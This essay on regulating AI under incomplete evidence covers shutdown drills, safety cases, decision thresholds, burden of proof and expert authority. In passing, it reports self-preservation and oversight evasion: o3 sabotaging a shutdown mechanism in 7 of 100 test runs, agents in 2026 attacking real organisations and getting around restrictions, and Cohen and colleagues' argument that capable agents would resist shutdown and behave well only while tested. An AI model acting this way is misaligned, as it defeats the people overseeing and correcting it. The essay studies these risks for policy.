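Drills would provide better evidence than a written procedure. An auditor could trigger a harmless alert without warning and measure the time until the last process ended, including those of any assistants an agent had recruited. Some drills should begin with a broken component, because the automatic stop on 20 September failed when OpenAI needed it. By the rule of three, 59 drills in a row without a failure would put a 95% upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate under similar conditions. Companies can probably run that many drills on a single agent, but could hardly do so on a service with millions of users.

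The company would also need a complete list of where its model runs. Stan, citing Bloomberg, notes that large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to keep working when one part fails, and that the developer may not control all of these centres. An auditor could pick sites from the list at random, including those of cloud providers, and test whether an order reaches them. The auditor should also look for copies missing from the list.

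A model might interfere with the switch as well. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 test runs, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial and the model is old, so 7% is a poor estimate of how often current products would do this. The result is still a good reason to keep the switch where the model cannot change it and to include attempts at interference in the drills.

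Finally, someone has to be willing to use the off switch. A night-shift engineer who can halt a service that earns millions of dollars an hour may wait for a manager unless the company has authorised her to act alone. Drills that include the decision to stop the system, and records of how long staff took to act on real alerts, would reveal such delays. A regulator could then compare the total time from the first sign of trouble to a complete stop with the time an AI agent needs to cause serious harm.

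## How should a regulator decide when the evidence is incomplete?

A regulator deciding on an AI system may have some test results, a proof about one component and a record of shutdown drills. Each leaves a different gap in the evidence, so the regulator needs a way to combine them and a rule for what happens if the combined evidence is still inconclusive.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "safe enough" means the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what level of risk is acceptable before anyone can write the argument.

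The argument starts with a top claim about what the system will not do, in what setting and over what period. It then gives sub-claims that together imply the top claim. Each sub-claim has its own evidence, and an honest author also lists the doubts that remain.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make for a system's safety into four kinds. The first is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. If it is able to, the developer can argue that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one. If the controls might fail, the developer can argue that the system is trustworthy and would not cause a catastrophe. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible. The first kind of argument is the easiest to check, but it stops working as models become more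 capable.

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. The shop gets about 200 requests a day, averaging €40 each, and the agent may pay at most €100 per refund and €10,000 a day. The top claim is that wrong refunds will cost the shop no more than €30,000 in any month.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot pay out more than the limits allow | A proof about the payment software, and trial payments above the limits, all refused | The agent may also be able to issue vouchers, which the proof does not cover |
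| In ordinary use, at most 1% of refunds are wrong | No errors in 300 past requests | Fraudsters will try things that past customers did not |
| If refunds go badly wrong, staff notice and stop the agent within two days | Two successful drills | Both drills simulated a sudden surge in refunds |

The sub-claims add up to the top claim. If 1% of 6,000 requests in a month are wrongly refunded, those 60 refunds cost at most €6,000. One serious failure could cost another €20,000 over two days, bringing the total to €26,000.

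The third sub-claim is the weakest. Staff who miss half of all failures would still catch two in a row a quarter of the time, and the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after two successes is 78%. The drills also tested the easy case. A fraudster who takes €1,000 a day in ten refunds would hardly show up in daily payments of €8,000, and would use up the whole €30,000 in a month.

The safety case is useful here because it shows what to work on next. Replaying more old requests would strengthen a sub-claim that is already fairly strong. If an employee instead checked 20 randomly chosen refunds a day and recognised any fraud among them, she would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the fraudster's refunds within three days, by which time he would have taken €3,000.

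The argument could be sound and still miss something important, because its top claim covers only the shop's money. It doesn't cover whether the agent wrongly refuses customers or gives someone's bank details to a stranger.

### Safety cases for training at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

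The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the main technical safeguards. Developers would track how well a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level of recognition that would block further progress. They would hide the model's written reasoning from the grading software so that the model does not learn to disguise it. They would also store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and install monitoring that can pause a run automatically. These guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's use inside or outside the company.

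In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The operational guidelines include approvals by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI carries out the reviews itself, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. A government could require the same documents and appoint its own reviewers, which would make the safety case part of regulation instead of self-regulation.

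Some outside checking has begun. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its alignment work and safeguards. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
- strong evaluations do not bring out subversion
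- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

These resemble the sub-claims of a safety case, and they depend on one another. If subversive reasoning can escape detection, a clean record of internal use is poor evidence that no model attempted subversion. Apollo therefore needs good evidence for the last claim before it can rely heavily on the third.

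Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

### The risk of confirming what one hopes

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and they tend to interpret unclear results in its favour. She would rather engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

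The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for decades. They had treated the safety case as paperwork and missed serious dangers.

AI developers have at least as strong a motive to reach the hopeful conclusion, since they can lose customers if they delay a model. OpenAI's guidelines partly counter this by providing for written dissents and "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that the project has failed and work out why. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries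 about the reliance on lists of risks, since a developer can address every item and still be surprised by a risk that nobody listed.

A regulator can reduce the bias by asking how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were false, as one does when calculating a test's likelihood ratio. She can also pay a second team to argue that the system is unsafe, and compare the two documents. Neither remedy helps much if the developer controls what the second team can see.

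### The evidence dilemma

A regulator who finds a safety case unconvincing can wait for better evidence, but waiting has its own risks. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma". AI develops quickly, while evidence about new risks and how to reduce them arrives slowly. Governments that act early may impose ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed to the danger in the meantime.

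Kolt and colleagues add that the case for intervening can get weaker while the evidence gets stronger. Closing a border early in a pandemic may keep the disease out, even though little is known about it. A month later, doctors know much more, but the disease has spread and closing the border does little good. Similarly, a regulator may have to act on a flaw in a widely used stock-trading tool before the full harm has occurred. This supports acting early only if the early measure would work, because a border closure that fails to stop the disease does harm whenever it is imposed.

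*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calls evidence irreplaceable, but argues that governments systematically neglect some risks when they set too high a standard for it. The paper compares recent calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when similar language helped industries play down the urgency of regulation and delay it. It argues that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence. It lists 15 goals for doing so, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, and finds that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more to meet them.

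The history of tobacco and fossil fuels shows that an industry can use demands for evidence to delay regulation. It is a weaker guide to whether any particular AI risk is real, because the dangers in those cases turned out to be serious. A list of past technological fears that came to nothing would give a different impression.

Rishi Bommasani and 19 other researchers argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that governments should base AI rules on credible evidence and systematic analysis, and should design rules that generate more evidence. For example, governments could require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect independent researchers who test models in good faith.

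The two groups therefore agree about much of what governments should do now. Duties to disclose and report are compatible with both positions, because they impose a relatively small burden and make later decisions better. The groups disagree mostly about restrictions, such as a ban on releasing a certain model, when the evidence for a danger is weak and could remain so for years. Casper and colleagues worry that a high standard of evidence would then favour the industry by default. Bommasani and colleagues worry more about policy that doesn't reflect what researchers know.

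Medicine offers a partial answer. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites GRADE, a framework that health panels use to turn evidence into recommendations. The panel rates how certain the evidence is, and considers benefits, harms, costs and fairness as separate questions. It can recommend action on weak evidence if the stakes justify it, as long as it says openly that the evidence is weak.

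### A worked decision

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 2% chance that a new model is dangerous. If it is, releasing it now will cause a loss of €1 billion. Delaying the release costs €10 million, because people go without a useful product, but gives the developer time to find and remove the danger. The expected loss from releasing now is 2% of €1 billion, or €20 million. This is more than the cost of delay, so the regulator should wait.

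A clean test result lowers the 2%. The odds of danger are 0.02 to 0.98, and she multiplies them by the test's likelihood ratio. The weak test in Kaur's example, with 520 clean prompts, has a ratio of 0.77:

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times 0.77 \approx 0.0157, \quad \text{a probability of about } 1.55\%$$

The expected harm falls to 15.5, and waiting is still better. A strong test with a ratio of 0.1 lowers the probability to about 0.2% and the expected harm to 2, so she should release the model.

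The decision changes at a probability of 1%, where the expected harm equals the loss from delay. To lower the probability from 2% to 1%, she needs a ratio of about 0.49. With Kaur's assumed failure rates, that would take about 1,400 clean and independent prompts instead of 520.

The same reasoning can help the regulator decide whether to pay for a test. The weak test is worth nothing here, because she will wait whether or not the model passes. Suppose the strong test passes 90% of acceptable models and 9% of dangerous ones, and she releases a model only if it passes. The average cost, including harm from dangerous models that pass and delay for all models that fail, is then about 3. Without the test, she would always wait, at a cost of 10, so she should be willing to spend up to about 7 on the test.

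### Figures that no test supplies

The test provides only the likelihood ratio, and even that depends on assumptions about how often dangerous and acceptable models fail it. The regulator needs other sources for the starting probability, the size of the loss and the harm caused by delay. The next table gives the expected harm of release and the better choice for several sets of figures.

| Chance of danger before the test | Loss | Cost of delay | No test | Weak clean test | Strong clean test |
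|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 10 | 20, wait | 15.5, wait | 2, release |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 10 | 5, release | 3.9, release | 0.5, release |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 100, wait | 79, wait | 11, wait |
| 2% | 10,000 | 10 | 200, wait | 155, wait | 20, wait |
| 2% | 1,000 | 30 | 20, release | 15.5, release | 2, release |

The test makes a difference only in the first row. Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about the release because one expects a loss ten times as large as the other does. Who may set these values is partly a political question.

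The calculation also assumes that a delay removes the danger completely. If the developer uses the time badly and the risk only halves, waiting prevents an average loss of 10 but also causes a loss of 10, so the regulator gains nothing by it. Before she orders a delay, she should ask what will happen during it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the first column. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate such a probability. An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from many similar accidents, but there is no comparable set of past cases for human extinction caused by AI. An astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from a theory of how asteroids move, but no such theory exists for AI. The third way is subjective judgement, which they do not think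 deserves much weight in policy just because it is expressed as a number.

They also point out that nobody can check who is good at forecasting very rare events. Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose one forecaster gives a type of event a 1% chance in each case, and another gives it 0.1%. It would take about 255 cases in which the event didn't happen to shift the odds by a factor of ten in favor of the second forecaster. There will never be 255 comparable chances of an AI catastrophe. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, even after long discussions, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

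Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the extreme risks were negligible, such as better defences against cyberattacks. This is good advice where such policies exist, but it does not settle every case. A regulator who has to decide about a release next week must judge the risk even if she declines to name a probability, because if she permits the release, she is treating the risk as small enough. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the state has to justify a restriction before imposing it and should not rely on a number that reasonable people reject, though this is a claim about the burden of proof rather than about probability.

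The objection is also stronger for extinction than for many other losses, such as fraud, hospital outages and data breaches, which happen often enough for people to estimate their frequency. And the regulator in the example only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 1%. She can permit the release without settling which estimate is right if every serious estimate is below 1%, but not if the estimates range from 0.38% to 3%.

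### When a loss cannot be undone

Suppose the company can withdraw the model after a month, when only a tenth of the loss has occurred. The expected harm of releasing it then falls from 20 to 2, and the regulator should permit the release without any test. If the company has published the model's parameters for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw the model, and the expected harm is 20 again, even though the probability of danger is the same.

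Incomplete evidence is a reason for staged releases. A company that starts with a thousand customers limits the loss while learning something about the risk. A regulator can usually end a mistaken delay the following month, whereas a mistaken release may be permanent. But delay can also do permanent harm. If a model would have helped doctors find tumours earlier, some patients will die during the delay.

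Averages are a poor guide to unrecoverable losses. An insurer can accept a bad year because premiums from other years make up for it. Suppose the strong test leaves each of 50 models with an independent 0.2% chance of being dangerous. The chance that at least one is dangerous is then about 9.5%. The benefits of the other models can make up for a loss of a few hundred million euros, but there may be no later benefits if the loss leaves a country unable to function.

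A regulator might therefore set a maximum probability for the worst losses, regardless of how much harm the delay causes. With a limit of 0.1%, she would have to refuse the model even after the strong test. This standard is stricter than comparing averages, and it makes the decision depend even more on the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

### Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive

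The burden of proof determines what happens when a regulator, a court or the public cannot tell whether a system is safe enough. The same model and the same evidence lead to three different outcomes under three kinds of legal regime.

Under *prior approval*, the developer has to show that the product is safe enough before selling it, as drug companies do with new medicines. If the evidence is inconclusive, the product stays off the market. The developer therefore has a strong reason to produce good tests, but it also loses sales when the regulator is too cautious. The model with a remaining 1.55% chance of danger would not be approved if the limit were 1%.

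Under *liability*, the developer can release the model without anyone's permission. To be compensated, a victim must normally show that the developer's product or conduct more likely than not caused the harm. A legal presumption that the product was defective makes compensation more likely, but it does not prevent the first accident.

*Disclosure rules* require the developer to publish how it manages risk. Under SB 53, a large developer can break the law by publishing nothing, misleading its readers or ignoring its own framework, but it does not have to prove beforehand that the model is safe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such published document. It covers the company's duties under both SB 53 and the AI Act, and OpenAI promises to update it as its processes and the legal requirements change. If the evidence in such a document is inconclusive, the model stays on the market,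 and anyone who wants it withdrawn has to make the case.

Much current law mixes these regimes. Under the AI Act, a model above the compute threshold is presumed to have systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise, but the provider does not need a licence to release it. Florida's attorney general has tried to shift the burden through the courts by asking, as thezvi reports, for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. If the court agreed, OpenAI would need something close to prior approval, but the ruling would apply only to OpenAI and only in this case.

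OpenAI has proposed moving some of the burden to developers. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed a set level of capability. They leave open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Independent enforcement is important because a duty to prove safety would have little effect if developers also judged the proof.

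The best regime depends on the kind of harm. Liability works reasonably well for harms that are limited, traceable and possible to compensate. Prior approval suits severe and irreversible harms if there is a test that a safe product could pass. Without such a test, requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban.

### Agents that nobody can safely test

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues (2024) accept this consequence for one kind of system in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period. Their argument concerns very capable agents of this kind, above all those trained by reinforcement learning:

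1. Such an agent aims to get as much reward as possible over a long time.
2. People could reduce its future reward by switching it off or changing its task, so a capable agent has an incentive to prevent them.
3. If testers try it out where it could escape their control, the test itself is dangerous.
4. If they try it out where it could not, a capable agent may recognise this and behave well until it has a better opportunity.
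5. So no test can be both safe and informative, and the developer has no way to discharge the burden of proof.

"Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents" concludes that governments should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and control the resources needed to build them. It does not claim that all other AI systems are safe.

The incidents of 2026 give the third step some support, since several companies' agents attacked real organisations during the companies' tests. The incidents are weaker evidence for the fourth step, because the agents left records that investigators could read and so did not conceal their behaviour perfectly.

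One objection is that the fourth step overestimates how well an agent can conceal its aim. If the agent sometimes gives itself away, clean tests are still informative, as with hidden objectives. Cohen and colleagues could reply that their proposal is about agents much more capable than today's, which will probably also be better at concealment. Both sides would then have to say how capable an agent must be before tests stop being informative, and nobody knows that.

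The scope of the ban would also be hard to define. Companies already train agents for tasks that take hours, and customers want agents that work for longer. A rule that covered every such agent would ban much of the current industry, while a rule based on training resources would have the weaknesses of a compute threshold. A country that enforced the ban alone would also give up the benefits of these agents without stopping developers elsewhere.

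One can reasonably argue that, for narrow tasks, safety does not have to come from testing the agent. In the gas-pipe example, a simple override kept the pressure within the limit whatever the AI system did. This argument is much less convincing for an agent with internet access, given how often agents got around their developers' restrictions in 2026.

The argument supports a conditional ban better than a permanent one. If regulators prohibit an agent because nobody can test it safely, they should lift the ban once safe testing becomes possible.

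### Rules that change with the evidence

Kolt and colleagues recommend borrowing from environmental policy, where regulators adjust rules in response to new information while keeping the same goals. The AI Act is difficult to amend, but its standards and code of practice can change without a new law. Such laws leave open what evidence should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency. However, companies cannot prepare for a change that nobody has described, and a regulator under pressure can always justify waiting for more evidence.

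A *trigger* is an event, defined in advance, that brings a duty into force. Many companies already use triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that such policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's safeguards are inadequate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations, so they decide how strictly the trigger binds the company.

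A trigger has to leave the regulator time to respond. If an ability doubles every four months and a regulator needs eight months to act, the trigger should be at a quarter of the dangerous level. If it doubles every 89 days, the trigger should be at less than a sixth. Uncertain forecasts are therefore a reason to set the trigger lower, though this will cause more false alarms.

It also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's proposal would base its limits on *perplexity*, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is another way to express a language model's loss. If the average loss is 0.69, the perplexity is $e^{0.69}$, or about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. InfoCom reports, citing TechCrunch, that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses the gains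 from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A smooth fall in loss is also a poor guide to when a particular dangerous ability will appear, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other evaluations as well.

If a rule has an *expiry date*, its supporters must show after, say, three years that it is still needed. Otherwise, people who think the rule has become useless must persuade a legislature to repeal it. An expiry date makes it easier to adopt a rule on weak evidence, since a mistaken rule will end unless it is renewed. But a useful rule may also lapse because the legislature is deadlocked, and companies may simply wait for a rule to end. A regulator can make approvals expire too, so that a developer has to renew its safety case when the model or its tools change.

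Neither device helps if no new evidence arrives before the review. A temporary rule should therefore include a duty to gather evidence, and the most useful evidence is whatever could change the decision. In the refund example, that would be a record of how quickly staff noticed fraud. For a frontier model, it might be the results of outside evaluations or a random sample of what its agents did.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a guide to the research still missing in each field. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including some from leading AI companies and government institutes. They stress that it is a consensus on research and not a policy document, but they sort the priorities by policy area. The table lists some of these priorities.

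| Policy area | Some of the research priorities |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Harder tests of offensive abilities; faster repair of software weaknesses; shared reports of serious incidents |
| Biological and chemical security | Studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities; thresholds for unacceptable risk; screening of DNA orders |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Shared filters for training data; safeguards that survive later changes to a model; measures of how often the harm occurs |
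| Mental health and consumer protection | Ways to measure whether models reinforce harmful beliefs; trials of effects on users, with gradual release |
| AI agents in the economy | Tests that match real reliability; defences against hidden instructions; ways to identify agents and trace their actions |
| Open-weight models | Tests of what a model can do after deliberate retraining for harm; lasting removal of dangerous knowledge |
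| Loss of control and automated AI development | Evaluations that still work when a model recognises them; clear red lines; checks on AI systems that supervise other AI systems |

Several priorities recur in every area, including agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for outside evaluators and shared incident reporting. Each would supply a figure the regulator in the worked example had to assume. Incident reports help estimate the chance of danger, and studies of what a model adds to an attacker's abilities help estimate both that chance and the size of the loss. Setting a threshold for unacceptable risk also requires a value judgment, which research can inform but not settle.

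The evidence is more complete in some areas than in others. On child safety, the contributors consider the science comparatively mature and name standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles, so a government could require companies to use existing filters now and review the details later. On loss of control, researchers do not yet have dependable ways to check the AI systems that developers increasingly use to supervise other AI systems. A rule could begin by requiring companies to give outside evaluators access and to report what they automate. It could also set stricter duties that take effect if the evaluators find that people can no longer follow the supervision.

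## Does technical expertise give anyone the right to make the rules?

Whoever sets a threshold for unacceptable risk makes a value judgement on behalf of everyone who bears that risk. One proposal is to leave the judgement to the people who understand the technology best. Philosophers call rule by the most knowledgeable *epistocracy*, and they have argued about it since Plato proposed that philosophers should rule. The idea is appealing for AI because few legislators could explain how a language model works. Many of the people who can explain it work for the companies that build these models.

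### The case for rule by experts

In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told NBC he would prefer that AI companies, rather than the government, set "reasonable boundaries" for the technology. He thought nobody outside the industry knew enough to set them, according to Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to Big Tech* (2023). Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?* quotes him as adding, "There's no one in the government who could get it right."

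There is a good case that experts have the right to make the rules. They know what is feasible. A legislator without their advice might demand a proof of safety for every AI system and so accidentally ban all frontier models. Experts can also act quickly. The leading scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles rose from almost nothing to over 60% in about six months, while the EU's main duties for high-risk AI systems will take effect more than three years after becoming law. Even a feasible, timely rule can do harm if the people writing it don't understand the subject. If a law made chatbots refuse every question about poisons, a parent could not use one to find out whether the berries her child has just eaten are dangerous.

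Some legislators agree that they lack the expertise to regulate AI. *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) quotes Ted Lieu, the congressman who later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, as saying that legislators "lack the necessary knowledge to set laws and guidelines". In a survey it cites, 87% of US government leaders saw significant gaps in their agencies' AI resources. Half of the agencies said earlier attempts at AI programmes had failed for lack of expertise.

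But Lieu wanted a public agency with technical staff to write the rules, whereas Schmidt wanted to leave them to the companies. Ignorance in government is at least as good a reason to hire experts as to let the companies make the rules, and the UK's AI Security Institute already tests some frontier models before their release. Hiring experts is difficult, though. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by Moritz von Knebel for the Canadian AI institute Mila, finds that the companies have almost all the expertise needed to govern frontier AI, and that regulators struggle to match their pay.

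The philosophical defence of giving the knowledgeable more power starts with juries. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan (2011) imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, one that relies on conspiracy theories, and one that convicts a defendant for being Muslim. He argues that the state should not enforce any of these verdicts, even if the defendant is guilty. His *competence principle* is that it is unjust to forcibly deprive people of life, liberty or property, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision made incompetently or by incompetent people.

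Governments also make high-stakes decisions that people cannot opt out of, so Brennan applies the principle to officials and to the voters who choose them. He would let citizens vote only if they had passed an exam on basic social science and the candidates. He doesn't discuss AI, but the principle readily applies to it. If a legislature banned a medical model because its members had confused it with the AI shown in films, patients who needed it would have the same complaint as the defendant.

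### Being right and being in charge

The best-known objection comes from another philosopher, David Estlund. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, breaks the argument for epistocracy into three claims:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure people use to make them.
2. A few people know better than the rest which decisions these are.
3. Their knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest.

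Many democrats attack an early step in this argument. As *Estlund on Epistocracy* recounts, some say political answers are a matter of personal preference, and others say everyone knows them equally well. Estlund finds neither reply convincing. He accepts that some people know better but denies that this gives them authority, meaning the moral power to create duties for others by commanding them. He calls the step from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he compares it to saying, "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule."

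His own argument can be set out like this:

1. Nobody has authority over others without a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept.
2. To justify rule by a group of experts on the basis of their expertise, one has to claim that they judge better than the people they would rule.
3. Whichever group one proposes, somebody with a qualified point of view can reject that claim.
4. So expertise alone does not give any group authority over others.

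Crazy or vicious points of view, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, are not qualified, but many mistaken ones are. Estlund argues that even if the pope knows God's will, it does not follow that a state may force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine.

Estlund argues that it can be reasonable to doubt even experts with a good record. He calls his argument the demographic objection and first raises it against John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Education improves judgement, but educated people may also share some trait that damages it. Choosing a balanced group of graduates could correct for race, class and sex, but Estlund thinks a reasonable person could still suspect a bias that nobody has measured, given the history of such privileges. Similarly, people who chose a career in AI may have started out unusually enthusiastic about it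 or unusually afraid of it, and a test of their technical knowledge would reveal neither.

Brennan replies that he never claimed experts should be bosses, only that incompetent people should not be. This avoids the fallacy as Estlund states it. But when some people lose the vote, the remaining voters rule over them, and those people can still ask for a justification. Brennan grants this for the sake of argument and calls his exam the lesser injustice. He compares it to a minimum voting age, which also excludes some competent people and draws a line that reasonable people dispute.

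The comparison works better for Brennan's exam than for rule by AI experts. Estlund objects that unequal voting rights put some people permanently under the rule of others, whereas under majority rule anyone may be in the minority on one decision and in the majority on the next. Brennan answers that nearly anyone could study and pass. But few citizens could become frontier AI researchers, so most would always be ruled by others.

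### A patient, a teacher and a plane crash

Suppose a doctor tells a singer that she will probably die within five years without a throat operation, and that the operation will end her career. She understands this and refuses. The doctor knows far more about throats than she does, and may be right that she will regret her decision, but he still may not operate. Estlund traces a doctor's right to treat a patient mainly to the patient's consent. The doctor's knowledge gives her a reason to consent, but he cannot consent for her.

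It is different when a person's ignorance endangers others. A teacher with infectious tuberculosis is sure he only has a cough and wants to keep teaching. His pupils have not agreed to the risk, so most people would say that somebody may keep him out of the classroom. That decision depends on a doctor's diagnosis, but the power to enforce it normally comes from a public health law. If the doctor locked him up herself, she would have no authority to hold him, even though her diagnosis was right.

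Both sides can use this case. Brennan can argue that ignorant voters also impose risks on other people, and a critic of the AI companies can argue that a developer does so when it releases a dangerous model, however much its engineers know. The case is a good argument for letting someone overrule those who endanger others, but that person need not be the one who knows most.

Estlund allows that expertise can help create authority in an emergency. In his example, after a plane crash, a flight attendant tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says so that they can help the injured, and Joe refuses. Estlund thinks Joe's refusal is wrong and therefore does not free him from her authority. She has that authority partly because her training and position make her likely to lead well, and small mistakes do not cancel it. If she sends Joe for bandages when he rightly thinks water is more urgent, he should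 normally still obey.

An engineer who notices an AI agent breaking into another company's servers is in a position similar to the flight attendant's, and her colleagues should probably follow her instructions until she has stopped it. It is much harder to defend permanent rule by experts this way, because a legislature, unlike the passengers in a burning plane, usually has months to hold a vote. Estlund also concludes only that Joe has a duty to obey, and leaves open whether the flight attendant may use force.

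*Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority can be justified as a remedy for other people's unreliability, but only if obeying the expert does not lead them into very similar problems. This condition does not depend on what reasonable people could accept. A regulator who can't tell whether a model is safe may be equally unable to tell which company's scientists to trust. If she obeyed one of them, she would still be relying on a judgement she is badly placed to make.

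### Questions that science cannot answer

Experts have a weaker claim to decide when they do not know the answer either. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg described questions that can be asked in scientific terms but that scientists cannot answer. One was whether a very small dose of radiation, 150 millirem, raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. This is a factual question, but Weinberg calculated that answering it by experiment with 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice.

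Weinberg called such questions "trans-scientific", along with questions about very unlikely accidents, some questions about human behaviour, and value judgements. The AI equivalents include whether a model will cause a catastrophe once in a billion uses, and whether it has a perfectly hidden objective. A researcher can have an opinion on either, but cannot support it with the kind of evidence that would normally entitle her to deference. Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to make clear where their science ended.

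Research can move the boundary between trans-scientific questions and questions that experts can settle. For example, Jones and colleagues' method of forecasting rare responses gives some information about failures too rare for a small test to find. Experts are also usually better than other people at judging whether such an extrapolation is plausible, so their views may deserve extra weight even on a trans-scientific question, though much less than on a question they can settle.

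### Deciding how much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements even when they only decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. To use Rudner's examples, it makes sense to demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty.

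Testers of AI systems make the same choice. To exclude a failure rate of 1%, 299 clean trials are enough at 95% confidence, but 99% confidence takes 459. Suppose a regulator rejects any system that fails even once:

| | 299 trials | 459 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving a system that fails 1% of the time | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of rejecting a system that fails 0.1% of the time | 26% | 37% |

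The longer test lets through fewer dangerous systems but rejects more of the safer ones. Statisticians can calculate both error rates, but not how many safer systems it is worth rejecting to keep out a dangerous one. That depends on who would use the systems and what would happen to those people if the systems failed.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. This is good advice for AI testers, who can report "no failures in 299 trials" and let a regulator set the required level of confidence.

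Researchers make value judgements early in their work, when they choose their methods and classify what they see, as the philosopher of science Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000. Her best-known example is a study of rats fed dioxin. Pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue on three occasions, years apart, and reported different numbers of tumours. Counting a doubtful case as a tumour risks making a chemical look more dangerous than it is, while leaving it out risks missing a cause of cancer. Somebody who grades a chatbot's answers has the same problem when an answer contains half of a recipe for a poison.

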